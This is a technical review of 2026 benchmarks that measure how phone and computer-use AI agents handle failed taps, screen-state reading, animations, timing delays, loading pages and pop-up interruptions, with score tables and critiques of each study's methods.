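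In *Don't Act Blindly*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do after a tap has no effect. They showed each model an unchanged Android screen and a record of an action it had supposedly already taken, then counted how often it repeated the failed action and how often it took the right action instead. They built the test from AndroidControl's harder tasks, and the last column gives the same models' accuracy on ordinary steps in those tasks.

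| Model | Repeated the failed action | Recovered correctly | Ordinary steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.0 | 21.9 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0 | 37.0 | 42.2 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 13.4 | 45.5 | 47.7 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 43.3 | 10.7 | 35.5 |
| VeriGUI-7B | 15.6 | 52.5 | 51.1 |

GPT-5.1's low recovery rate is almost the same as its accuracy on ordinary steps. The two rates are also roughly equal for every other model here except OS-Atlas-7B, which often seems to have acted as if the false record were correct. The other models failed mainly because they chose the wrong target or missed the right one, as they also often did on ordinary steps.

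Zhang and colleagues trained their own model, VeriGUI, to write down the result it expects from each action and then check the next screen against it. About 30 per cent of the examples in the first stage of training showed failed actions. In the smaller version, training only on successful recordings lowered the recovery rate from 35.0 to 29.7 per cent, while including failures raised it to 45.5 per cent. Both the training and the test assume that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged, so they don't cover mistakes such as a tap that turns off the wrong switch.

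### Reading the state of a whole phone screen

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ECHOES*, built a test called ECHOESBMK from screens on which real agents had run into trouble. It has 9,061 questions, and people reviewed every one. Two of its seven tasks concern single elements: naming what a control does and finding a control from its function. Four concern the state of the whole screen:

- which tab is active (123 questions)
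- whether a dialog, menu or other layer lies in front of the page, and what it is (577)
- whether anything blocks the requested action, such as a demand to buy a membership (246)
- which items or values the user has selected (118)

The seventh task has 3,291 questions about what changed between two screens. In one example, the 22:15 alarm has gone from off to on, and the countdown to the next alarm has changed with it.

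Scores in the table are out of 100. The last column shows the average number of points a model loses across the four whole-screen tasks when it has to work from its own written notes.

| Model | Active tab | Front layer | Blocking | Selection | Change | Loss in notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.5 | 76.7 | 75.3 | 34.7 | 71.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.7 | 80.1 | 80.8 | 41.5 | 75.4 | 8.9 |
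| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 63.4 | 79.2 | 84.8 | 30.7 | 79.2 | 6.3 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 67.5 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 37.0 | 72.9 | 6.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 54.5 | 79.9 | 76.8 | 25.4 | 66.0 | 13.2 |
| ECHOES-8B | 72.4 | 84.2 | 87.0 | 47.1 | 79.2 | 2.1 |

Even the best models described the change between two screens wrongly about a fifth of the time. Selection was harder, and no model scored as high as 50. There were only 118 selection questions, so each score is uncertain by about nine points either way, and ECHOES-8B's lead over Qwen3.5-27B on them could be due to chance.

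All the models in this test are open and of moderate size. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only on choosing the next action in recorded tasks. On GUI-Odyssey, GPT-5.5 matched the recorded action 48.8 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.9 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent for ECHOES-8B. Those scores also depend on aiming and planning, so they don't show how well either model reads screen states.

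### What survives in the agent's notes

Agents that keep notes instead of old screenshots, such as *HyMobileAgent*, never compare two screenshots directly. They can notice a change only if they recorded the earlier state correctly.

To measure what gets lost, Guo and colleagues have a model write a summary of a screen. The model then answers the same questions twice, once from the screenshot and once from the summary alone. They call the difference the perception-memory fidelity gap:

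gap = max(0, score from screenshot − score from notes)

The gap is an average across the four whole-screen tasks. Each summary covers a single screen, so the gap doesn't include errors that build up as an agent rewrites its notes over a long task.

A model that reads screens well does not necessarily take good notes. Qwen3.5-27B read all four kinds of state better than Qwen3-VL-8B, but its scores fell more when it relied on its notes instead of the screenshot. In every model, scores fell most on the active tab. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 54.5 on it from the screenshot and 15.5 from its notes, perhaps because it often left the tab out of them. The small drops on selection are weak evidence of good notes, since a model that misreads most selections already has a low score that cannot fall much further.

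ECHOES-8B narrowed the gap to 2.1 points, from 5.4 for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it is built on. At each step it rewrites a note of at most 128 tokens (about 100 words), reasons about what to do and then acts. It was first trained on about 10,000 examples with notes written by GPT-5.6. In the next stage, its teacher was a copy of the model that was given up to four earlier screenshots. The teacher assessed every word of the student's notes, reasoning and actions, which pushed the student to write down what those screenshots showed. The student was also rewarded for correct actions, and these rewards counted for more as its performance caught up with the teacher's.

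Guo and colleagues tested the parts of this training on GUI-Odyssey, not on ECHOESBMK. The results are therefore direct evidence of what improved the choice of actions, but only indirect evidence of what closed the gap. After the first stage, the model matched 56.2 per cent of recorded actions. Adding only rewards raised this to 63.7 per cent, and adding only the teacher raised it to 64.0 per cent. Adding both, with the balance between them adjusted to the student's progress, raised it to 68.6 per cent.

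The content of the notes also mattered. The trained model's score fell to 53.4 per cent without notes. It was 55.2 per cent with notes from a different task, 57.4 per cent with outdated notes and 60.5 per cent with a generic running summary.

Keeping the old screenshots is a simpler remedy. On GUI-Odyssey tasks of 13 steps or more, the original Qwen3-VL-8B matched 45.5 per cent of actions when it saw only the current screen. Adding one earlier screenshot raised this to 50.3 per cent, and adding four raised it to 55.5 per cent. Keeping all of them added less than one further percentage point. ECHOES-8B reached 67.8 per cent on the same tasks with notes alone, but it had also received far more training in choosing actions.

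## Animation, video and information that soon disappears

Comparing the screens before and after a tap reveals only changes that last. When a user enters the wrong password, some apps briefly shake the password box. Screenshots from before and after the shake may look the same, so an agent could conclude that the app is still checking the password.

A screenshot of a countdown shows how many seconds were left when the phone captured it, but not how many remain when the model replies. A message that a setting could not be saved may fade before the next screenshot. A screenshot of a playing video leaves out everything that came before it and may not show that the video is playing.

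Suppose an event lasts *d* seconds and an agent takes a screenshot every *T* seconds. If *d* is shorter than *T* and the timing of the two is unrelated, the chance that a screenshot catches the event is

*d*/*T*

*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) timed 609 brief events in videos ranging from sport to interface recordings. The median event lasted 0.54 seconds. An agent that takes a screenshot every five seconds would catch an event of that length about 11 per cent of the time, rising to 54 per cent with a screenshot every second. Even then, one frame may not be enough, because a single frame of a shaking password box shows only a box slightly off-centre.

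On a phone, the agent's own taps trigger many of these events. A screenshot taken immediately after a tap may be too early to catch a message, and one taken after the page has settled may be too late.

### Recognising motion and its purpose

In *Beyond Screenshots*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models understand animations when they do see them. Their test set, AniMINT, has 300 animations from phones, computers and websites, with a median length of 3.6 seconds. They tested nine models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models received ten frames per second, with a green box around the part that moved.

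The researchers first checked whether models could recognise simple motions, using separate clips of a shape that moved, rotated, faded or changed in size, colour, sharpness or form. The models were right 96 per cent of the time on average, and five of them made no mistakes. However, the test used only one clip for each kind of motion, and each model saw that clip ten times with the answer options in a different order. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised movement in only one of its ten attempts, usually mistaking it for fading.

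Models did much worse at identifying what a real animation was for. Three interface design practitioners had sorted the 300 clips into seven purposes, and the models had to choose the right purpose for each clip. The last two columns show the percentage of clips with each purpose that the models identified correctly. The clip counts are calculated from the error counts and rates that Liang and colleagues report.

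| Purpose | What the animation does | Clips | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition | Supports a change of layout | 45 | 51 | 53 |
| Demonstration | Shows how something works | 20 | 65 | 80 |
| Guidance | Leads the user to an action | 26 | 73 | 73 |
| Feedback | Responds to what the user did | 42 | 86 | 69 |
| Visualisation | Represents status or data | 115 | 77 | 79 |
| Highlight | Draws attention to something | 38 | 32 | 32 |
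| Aesthetic | Adds visual or emotional appeal | 14 | 7 | 14 |

Both models scored 64 per cent overall, the highest of the nine. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 39 per cent, only one point more than a model would score by always answering "visualisation". Random guessing would score 14 per cent.

The models made some errors by relying on the text in the last frame. In one clip, the McDonald's logo bounces into view and the clip ends with the text "Your order is confirmed". The experts labelled the animation aesthetic, but six of the nine models called it feedback.

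Models also had trouble with small moving areas. The animated part covered 24 per cent of the screen on average in clips that most models got right, and 14 per cent in clips where no majority of models agreed on an answer. In one clip, four models described the page around a small countdown indicator instead of the indicator itself. The researchers may have made this worse by shrinking every frame to at most 480 pixels on its longer side. At that size, a phone screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels would shrink to 216 by 480, and a 30-pixel shake to 6 pixels.

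In other cases, the models' answers did not account for what the user had been doing. One clip looks like an ordinary transition from the Android home screen to the list of apps. According to the accompanying text, the user had repeatedly failed to swipe up correctly, so the phone was demonstrating the gesture. Eight of the nine models still described the clip as a transition.

Some labels are matters of judgement. The McDonald's animation appears in response to the user's order, so it fits the definitions of both feedback and an aesthetic effect. The experts' agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is good but leaves room for dispute. Even so, disputes about the two vaguest categories, highlight and aesthetic, cannot explain most of the errors. Clips in those categories account for 38 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 107 mistakes, and the model would still have scored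 only 72 per cent if those clips were excluded.

### Understanding what an animation means

An agent needs to understand what an animation means more than it needs to categorise it correctly. To test whether models understand this meaning, Liang and colleagues collected ten descriptions of each animation from a pool of 300 people, and GPT-5 summarised each set of ten. GPT-5-mini then scored the nine models' own interpretations from 0 to 5 for how closely they matched the summaries. A score of 3 means that the gist is right but an important detail is missing, added or slightly wrong. Average scores ranged from 2.71 for GLM-4.5V to 3.47 for o3.

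The paper reports a substantial gap between models and people, but it didn't score people the same way. A fair comparison would measure how well one person's description matches the other nine. o3's average fell to 2.73 when the judge compared its answers with individual descriptions instead of the summary. People's descriptions evidently vary, so a typical person might also score well below 5.

The models' failure on the shaking password box is clearer, since most users know what the shake means. Five of the nine models scored 0 on it. GLM-4.5V reported no visible animation, and o3 described a nonexistent collapsing progress bar. Five models wrote that the system was verifying the password, which is the right category of animation but the wrong message. An agent that made this mistake would wait for a login that had already failed.

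This pattern was common among feedback animations. They were among the easiest to categorise, yet at least one model gave an unrelated interpretation for 66.7 per cent of them, compared with 11 to 26 per cent for animations with other purposes. Liang and colleagues suggest that feedback animations are harder to interpret because they are often short and involve little visible change.

The researchers then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash three kinds of help. The first was an image that blended the last six frames, so a moving object left a trail. The second was a description of the situation and what the user had just done. The third was a human-written caption describing the motion.

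| Help given | Purpose correct (%) | Interpretation score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 3.15 |
| Blended image | 52 | 3.08 |
| Context | 58 | 3.30 |
| Caption | 57 | 3.50 |
| All three | 61 | 3.52 |

All three together significantly improved the interpretations but not the choice of purpose. Liang and colleagues credit the combination, but the caption alone did almost as well on interpretation. The model could often work out what an animation meant once someone had described the motion. Its main difficulty was therefore probably seeing the motion, which a phone agent has to do without anyone writing captions for it.

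### Tasks that depend on a vanished screen

Missing a brief event matters most when the rest of the task depends on it. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, built DynamicGUIBench from 149 live tasks on desktop computers. The tasks involve four kinds of change:

- an interruption, such as a warning or failed login, that the agent must deal with before continuing
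- a reference to something recent, such as the last setting used, that the screen may no longer show
- a list, such as an inbox, whose contents or order change while the agent works
- an instruction to act on something in a text, image or video that may appear only briefly

In one task, a login page briefly shows a cache error message that says to click "Refresh". An ordinary agent missed the message and kept clicking "Login".

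The best existing model in the test, Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 15.1 per cent of the tasks, and o3 completed 8.7 per cent. The researchers then built an agent called DynamicUI around Qwen3-VL-8B. It records the screen continuously and groups frames that look alike. A model captions a representative frame from each group and rates its relevance to the task. If no frame is rated relevant enough, the agent doubles the number of groups and tries again. DynamicUI completed 22.1 per cent of the tasks.

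Choosing frames from the recording accounted for only a third of this gain. On its own, it raised the success rate to 17.4 per cent, or about three more tasks, while adding one evenly sampled frame gave 16.8 per cent. Most of the remaining gain came from GPT-5.4-mini, which reviewed the agent's progress and advised it on what to do next. When Qwen3-VL-8B did this reviewing itself, the success rate fell to 11.3 per cent, below the model's rate without any help.

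DynamicUI did best on tasks with interruptions, though the paper gives its success rate on them as both 31.3 and 43.8 per cent. It completed 22.7 per cent of the tasks with changing lists. The paper's figures for the other two kinds of task also conflict, but none is above 20 per cent.

### Adding sound and video at each step

*OmniGUI* (Henry, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much motion and sound help models use Android phones. Ten experienced users recorded 709 tasks in 29 apps, a total of 2,579 steps. At each step, the model gets the current screenshot and the video and sound since the previous action, and must choose the action the person took. As in other tests on recorded screens, the next step still comes from the recording if the model chooses wrongly.

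Gemini 3 Pro did best, getting 63.6 per cent of steps and 33.4 per cent of whole tasks right. (The paper's text gives 66.4 and 33.1 per cent, but its detailed results all match the figures used here.) The best open model, Qwen3-Omni, got 32.3 per cent of steps and 5.1 per cent of whole tasks right.

Annotators sorted the tasks by whether sound or video was necessary for at least one step, helpful but not necessary, or irrelevant. The table shows the percentage of steps that two models got right with and without sound and video.

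| Model and input | Necessary | Helpful | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with video and sound | 57.9 | 65.2 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, screenshots only | 48.9 | 59.0 | 68.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with video and sound | 35.4 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, screenshots only | 28.2 | 36.2 | 48.3 |

Video mattered more than sound. On tasks where one or both were necessary, Gemini 3 Pro lost 7.9 points without video and 2.0 without sound. With only screenshots, its success on whole tasks fell from 33.2 to 17.2 per cent. That rate should have been close to zero, since each task has at least one step that supposedly cannot be decided from a screenshot. The model may have guessed some of those steps correctly, or the annotators may have labelled sound or video necessary when it was not.

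Extra input can also lower accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash's step accuracy fell by nine points when it received video and sound unrelated to the task. The newer Gemini 3 Pro was unaffected on the same measure.

Models did not always use the sound they were given. In one task, the agent had to tap "Share" in the Vimeo app when the narrator paused. Gemini 3 Pro correctly waited while the narrator spoke, but kept waiting after the narration paused. *OmniGUI* doesn't test whether a tap would arrive in time, because the recording stops while the model decides.

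### Deciding what to watch

Content in a short-video app keeps moving whether or not the agent acts, so the agent has to decide how much to watch. In *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with LivingScreen, a browser-based replica of a Chinese short-video app on a phone-shaped screen. A model can take a screenshot or record a clip with a length and frame rate it chooses.

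The 499 tasks come in three groups. Basic actions include liking a video or moving to a given point in it. Understanding tasks require the model to combine information from several videos and their comments. Applied tasks include checking a disputed claim or finding and reporting a video that breaks a rule. The table shows, in per cent, each model's success rates and the average share of the available video it recorded.

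| | All tasks | Basic actions | Understanding | Applied tasks | Video watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 94.1 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.3 | 90.4 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.2 | 87.7 | 64.2 | 46.8 | 11.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 65.6 | 86.8 | 64.4 | 45.5 | 25.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.6 | 64.0 | 45.1 | 27.7 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.8 | 50.9 | 38.4 | 0.0 | 14.4 |

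Three models took video directly, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 received clips as a series of images. This may have put those two at a disadvantage, but it cannot be the only reason for their low scores. GPT-5.5 failed almost half of the basic actions, which require hardly any watching, so it also had trouble operating the app.

People succeeded more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash while watching slightly less video. On the two harder groups of tasks, people watched a tenth or less of each video in 52 per cent of cases, apparently to decide whether it was worth more time. Each of the four strongest models did this with at most 26 per cent of videos. An annotator reviewed 100 attempts by each of these models. In 39 to 61 per cent of attempts, the model watched too little of a video that mattered, and in 25 to 43 per cent it spent too long on one that was irrelevant or that it had already understood.

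Instructions changed how much video Doubao-Seed-1.8 watched but lowered its success rate. Telling it to glance at each video first and watch longer only if the video seemed relevant lowered the rate from 65.6 to 59.4 per cent. Telling it to watch less lowered the rate to 56.3 per cent, and telling it to watch more lowered it to 57.1 per cent. Yao and colleagues conclude that the models lack the ability to control their watching, not just the awareness that they should. That is plausible, but the experiment covers one model and one wording of each instruction.

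### More frames, selected frames or continuous video

For *GUI-WORLD*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 12,379 interface videos and tested models on them. GPT-4o answered 84.8 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly from a few stills that people had picked out, while the best existing video model scored 49.4 per cent. On open questions, GPT-4o scored slightly higher with the hand-picked stills (3.57 out of 5) than with evenly spaced ones (3.44).

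*Moment-Video*, which is more recent, has 1,000 questions about brief events, 218 of them in interface recordings. People answered 82.8 per cent of a sample of the interface questions correctly. Seed-2.0-Pro, the best model overall in the main test, answered 33.9 per cent, and DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash reached 40.8 per cent with eight frames per second. The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage, because they had to answer each multiple-choice question correctly several times, with the options in a different order each time.

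Sending more frames per second helps some models much more than others. Across all 1,000 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 26.9 per cent at one frame per second to 38.3 per cent at five, then fell to 36.6 per cent at sixteen. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy was less than two percentage points higher at sixteen frames per second than at one.

Most of the remaining errors occur even when the frames contain enough evidence to answer the question. Liu, Zhu and colleagues had two people check the frames sent to four open models for 300 of the questions. At eight frames per second, the frames contained enough evidence for 278 to 291 questions, depending on the model, but the models answered only 21 to 32 per cent of those correctly.

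Selecting frames saves space in the model's input, but it can discard the event that matters. Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared two automatic selection methods against evenly spaced frames, using 64 frames each time. The evenly spaced frames caught 582 of the 609 brief events, while the automatic methods caught between 559 and 567. Accuracy changed by no more than one point for any of the three models tested. Selection also takes extra work, since DynamicUI captions and rates frames before every action.

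Giving a model continuous video means the user doesn't have to choose frames in advance, but the provider's software usually still samples the video. In AniMINT, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the purpose of an animation 63 per cent of the time from video and 64 per cent from frames. On *Moment-Video*, Seed-2.0-Pro scored 39.6 per cent with its provider's video processing and 24.0 per cent with at most 64 frames, sampled at one per second. The smaller Seed-2.0-Lite did slightly worse with the provider's processing than with the sampled frames. The provider doesn't reveal how many frames its software uses, so Seed-2.0-Pro may have scored higher because it received more of them.

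The main drawback of video is the size of the input. A full-resolution phone screenshot of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels takes up 3,354 of Claude's image patches. A typical AniMINT animation at ten frames per second has about 36 frames, which would take up 120,744 patches at that resolution. Shrinking each frame to 216 by 480 pixels cuts the total to 5,184, or about one and a half full-resolution screenshots, but small text and slight movements may be lost. *OmniGUI* combines a high-resolution screenshot for detail with a video clip for motion. Recording a clip also takes time, so the agent's next tap may arrive after the screen has changed.

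## Pop-ups, loading screens and taps that arrive too late

A model can read a screenshot correctly and choose the right tap, but still fail because the screen changed before the tap landed. Suppose a banner opens at the top of the notification page and pushes every switch down. A tap aimed at a switch's old position could change the setting in the row above. Anyone who compared that tap with the new screen might wrongly conclude that the model had misread the screenshot.

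### Four events and four failures

*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tracks four events: the screen changes, a screenshot reaches the agent, the agent's decision becomes final, and the action reaches the app. The paper distinguishes four failures by where in this sequence the action goes wrong. The table gives an invented example of each, for a notification that appears at 0 seconds and disappears at 4 seconds.

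| Failure | Screenshots | Decision final | Tap arrives | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 4.5 s | – | – | No screenshot showed the notification |
| Stale | 1.0 s, 4.1 s | 4.5 s | 4.6 s | The agent used the first screenshot, although the second showed that the notification had gone |
| Invalidated | 1.0 s | 3.9 s | 4.1 s | The notification disappeared between the decision and the tap |
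| Late | 1.0 s | 6.3 s | 6.4 s | The model was still thinking when the notification disappeared |

The categories overlap, since any tap that arrives after 4 seconds is late in the ordinary sense. They are useful mainly because they point to different remedies. An agent that misses events needs to take screenshots more often, while one that acts on stale information needs a way to revise a decision already in progress.

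Response time alone is not enough to distinguish these failures. In two of Chen and Wang's trials, the agent clicked 400 milliseconds after the screenshot and missed a notification. In one trial, the notification disappeared after the decision was final, so the agent needed to click sooner after the decision. In the other, the notification disappeared before the decision but was still visible in the latest screenshot, so the agent needed a more recent screenshot.

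### Paused, replayed and live screens

To separate bad timing from bad choices, Chen and Wang ran the same tasks three ways. In the paused condition, the screen stayed frozen until the model answered. In the replay condition, the model received the same changing screenshots as in a live run, at the same times, but an answer that was right for the first screenshot still counted as correct. In the live condition, the answer had to be right when the app received it.

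One agent, which used separate models to plan actions and locate elements, succeeded 96 per cent of the time in replay and 29 per cent live. It received the same screenshots on the same schedule both times, so misreading the screen cannot explain the drop. Another agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, clicked a notification correctly in every paused and replayed trial but in none of the live ones. It took 5.3 seconds to respond, and the notification disappeared after 4.

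An action can also meet its deadline and still be wrong. When Qwen3.8-27B had to click a balloon moving at 8 pixels per second, its success rate fell from 100 per cent in replay to zero live, because it clicked where the balloon had been. The same happened in a simulated trading task where the buy signal changed to a sell signal after two seconds.

Chen and Wang built five small tasks to expose timing problems. They chose when each screen would change and tested only agents that had already passed the paused version. The results show that timing alone can make a capable agent fail, but not how often this happens on a phone. The models also ran on a single NVIDIA GB10 processor, and on faster hardware they would meet some of the deadlines they missed.

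Ordinary tests rarely reveal this problem. AndroidWorld, for example, keeps running while a model thinks, but Chen and Wang note that a late action does not affect the model's score.

### Updating a tap before sending it

An agent that detects a screen change while its model is running can keep the original action, restart the model with a new screenshot, or update only the detail that has changed. Chen and Wang compared these options using Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows how many trials out of 100 succeeded.

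| What changed | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moved at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon moved at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moved at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumped once, then stopped | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changed once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner pushed a button down | 0 | – | 100 |

Updating the position of a pending click raised success on the faster balloons from zero to 100 per cent, even though the model took just as long to respond. The update took about a thousandth of a second, while restarting the model added up to 6.1 seconds. With a smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, updating raised success from zero to 69 per cent.

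Restarting worked when the screen changed once and then stayed still. It failed on the balloon moving at 2 pixels per second, which Chen and Wang blame on the extra delay. This is odd, because the restarted model worked from a newer screenshot, so its click should have been no more out of date than the original click unless the second response took longer.

The updates worked so well partly because Chen and Wang wrote them for each task. They programmed their software to follow a balloon or read a new code, whereas a phone agent would first have to work out which details of its plan might change. Updating a position also doesn't help when the right action changes, as in the trading task. On DynaCU-Bench, a broader test with timed tasks, Chen and Wang's own agent completed at most 49 of 100.

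Their agent also responds faster than Agent S3, which writes out long checks, analyses and plans. When both used the same 27-billion-parameter model, their agent's typical response time was 85.5 per cent shorter, mostly because the model wrote less. When the agents had 8 seconds to respond, theirs succeeded in every trial and Agent S3 in none. With 16 seconds, Agent S3 succeeded in 88 per cent of trials.

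### Telling a loading screen from a finished one

An agent can avoid acting on a half-loaded page by waiting before it takes a screenshot, but it has to decide how long to wait. *WAITLENS* (Ikeura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Meituan, a Chinese local-services company whose app-testing agents waited 20 seconds after every action. In 468 taps on cheap phones with slow connections, the median page took about 7 seconds to show enough of the result for the agent to choose its next action. All but five pages did so within 20 seconds.

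The researchers tested whether models could recognise when a page was ready, using 848 moments from other recordings. Each model received the screenshot taken before the action, up to four later screenshots and the current one. WaitLens is a version of Qwen3-VL-2B that the researchers trained for this task. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct overall | Unready pages called ready | Ready pages called unready |
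|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 54.1 | 75.4 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 59.6 | 74.9 | 4.8 |
| WaitLens | 86.1 | 24.6 | 2.9 |

A model that always answered "ready" would score 49.2 per cent, so Qwen3.8-Max scored only about ten points higher. An agent with the same tendency to answer "ready" would often act too soon. But the models did not know what the user had just tapped or what the tester wanted to see. A phone agent has this information and might do better.

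WaitLens made two typical mistakes. Sometimes it accepted a page whose header had loaded but whose list of products had not, perhaps because the missing list looked like ordinary blank space. In other cases the page looked complete, but a price or a shop's opening status changed moments later. Even a careful reading of the screenshot could not have revealed that change, so an agent would need to know that such prices often load late.

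Ikeura and colleagues then replayed 3,868 interactions from Meituan's daily testing, in which pages usually loaded faster. A screenshot taken after a fixed wait of one second would have shown an unfinished page 71.8 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 13.2 per cent with a three-second wait, 8.0 per cent with five seconds and 2.3 per cent with ten. Schmid's phone code takes its screenshot immediately after a tap, so it would probably often capture unfinished pages on phones like these.

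WaitLens waited 2.2 seconds on average but still returned 15.6 per cent of screenshots too early. A fixed three-second wait was slightly safer and took less than a second longer per action. Ikeura and colleagues reply that a tester could not know in advance that three seconds would suit these phones and connections.

### Frozen screens and pop-ups in whole tasks

Those recordings cannot show what an agent would have done with an unfinished page. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how similar problems affect whole tasks. The study extended AndroidWorld to 236 tasks and introduced one disturbance at a random step in each run. The pop-ups included permission requests, notification banners and full-screen advertisements. Unlike some interruptions in DynamicGUIBench, they contained nothing the agent needed for its task.

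In other runs, the model received the screenshot from three steps earlier, the phone ignored every action for a while, or the phone suddenly switched to its home screen or list of recent apps. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| | No disturbance | Pop-up | Old screenshot | Frozen phone | Sudden exit from the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2 | 64.8 | 66.9 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
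| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9 | 61.9 | 60.2 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3 | 55.1 | 57.6 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 42.4 | 26.3 |
| People | 94.1 | 94.1 | – | 93.2 | 92.8 |

A single pop-up lowered the task completion rates of the three larger models by about ten points each and that of GUI-Owl-7B by twice as much, but did not affect people's completion rate. A task counted as complete if the agent succeeded in any of three attempts, so a user who ran each task once would see more failures than reported.

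*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used more complex interruptions in 152 tasks across seven popular Android apps. The interruptions included low-battery warnings, lost Wi-Fi, app crashes, permission requests and update prompts. For some of them, the agent's response affected what happened next. For example, if the agent refused to let a map app use the phone's location, the app closed. If it agreed, the settings opened, and the agent had to find its way back.

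The first two columns of figures in the table are success rates in per cent. The last two are numbers of tasks, calculated from the rates Chen and colleagues report.

| Model | Uninterrupted | Interrupted | Completed only when uninterrupted | Completed only when interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3 | 68.4 | 32 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 60.5 | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1 | 46.1 | 49 | 14 |
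| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7 | 39.5 | 40 | 23 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9 | 27.0 | 55 | 5 |

GPT-4o completed 22 tasks with an interruption that it had failed without one. Interruptions are unlikely to have helped that often, so its results must vary considerably between runs. Chance probably also caused some of its 35 losses. Its overall drop of 8.6 points is therefore a better measure of the harm than the 35 losses.

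### Advertisements in recorded tasks

*SMAN-Bench* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 tasks recorded in 20 apps with many advertisements and pop-ups. Each task has at least five steps with an interruption or other distraction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 15.5 per cent of these tasks, compared with 39.0 per cent of ordinary tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 15.0 per cent, compared with about 39 per cent of ordinary tasks.

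The advertisements may account for only part of that gap, because the two sets also differ in their apps and task length. Tasks with advertisements average 12.7 steps, compared with 8.2 for the longer group of ordinary tasks, and more steps give an agent more chances to make a mistake.

Xu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by inserting one advertisement into each recorded task in Android-In-The-Zoo. Qwen2-VL-7B's single-step accuracy fell from 46.9 to 43.9 per cent, and OS-Atlas-7B's fell from 48.6 to 45.1 per cent. On the advertisements, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy was only 17.4 per cent and OS-Atlas-7B's was only 21.7 per cent.

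One advertisement in every eight to ten steps would be enough to produce the overall drop, even if accuracy on the other steps did not change. The advertisements may therefore have done little harm to accuracy on the steps around them. They could do more harm in a real app, where a mistaken tap on an advertisement can open another app.

Some advertisements close by themselves after a countdown, so a tap meant for the close button may land on whatever was behind the ad. Others cannot be closed for the first few seconds, so an agent may tap the right button and see nothing happen.

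### Misreading a pop-up or mishandling it

Models misread some dialogs. Two of them, for example, wrongly treated the Safari notice as blocking the icons behind it. But most of the evidence on interruptions suggests that agents detect the pop-up and then handle it badly.

Chen and colleagues compared dialogs that had a "Close" button with dialogs that offered only a more complicated choice, such as "Install Now". Of the tasks that AgentCPM-GUI-8B had completed without an interruption, it completed 82 per cent when it could close the dialog and 9 per cent when it had to install the update and return to its task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell from 96 to 41 per cent. Both models could evidently recognise and dismiss a dialog, so their main difficulty was with the extra steps.

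Gan and colleagues do not sort pop-up failures by cause, but they also tested sudden exits from the app. All four models in the table did worse after an exit than after a pop-up, even though an exit leaves no pop-up to misread. Finding the way back to a task therefore seems hard enough to cause many failures by itself.

*AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) examined failed attempts by eight open models and found two common problems with interruptions. In the first, the agent treats the pop-up as part of its task. GUI-Owl-32B was supposed to record an audio clip, but it followed a security warning into the phone's security settings and never returned. The model may have read the warning correctly but misjudged whether it mattered.

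In the second, the agent dismisses the pop-up and then loses track of the task. It may resume at the wrong step, start again or declare the task complete. Liu and colleagues do not report how common each problem was, but they report that message notifications reduced the average success rate of six models from 73 to 13 per cent. Each model attempted only five such tasks.

An agent's memory can also cause a misreading after an interruption. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o typed a book title into a shopping app, which then crashed. GPT-4o correctly reopened the app and returned to the search page, but it pressed "search" without retyping the title, although the search box now contained the app's own suggestion. It apparently relied on its record of having typed the title instead of checking the box.

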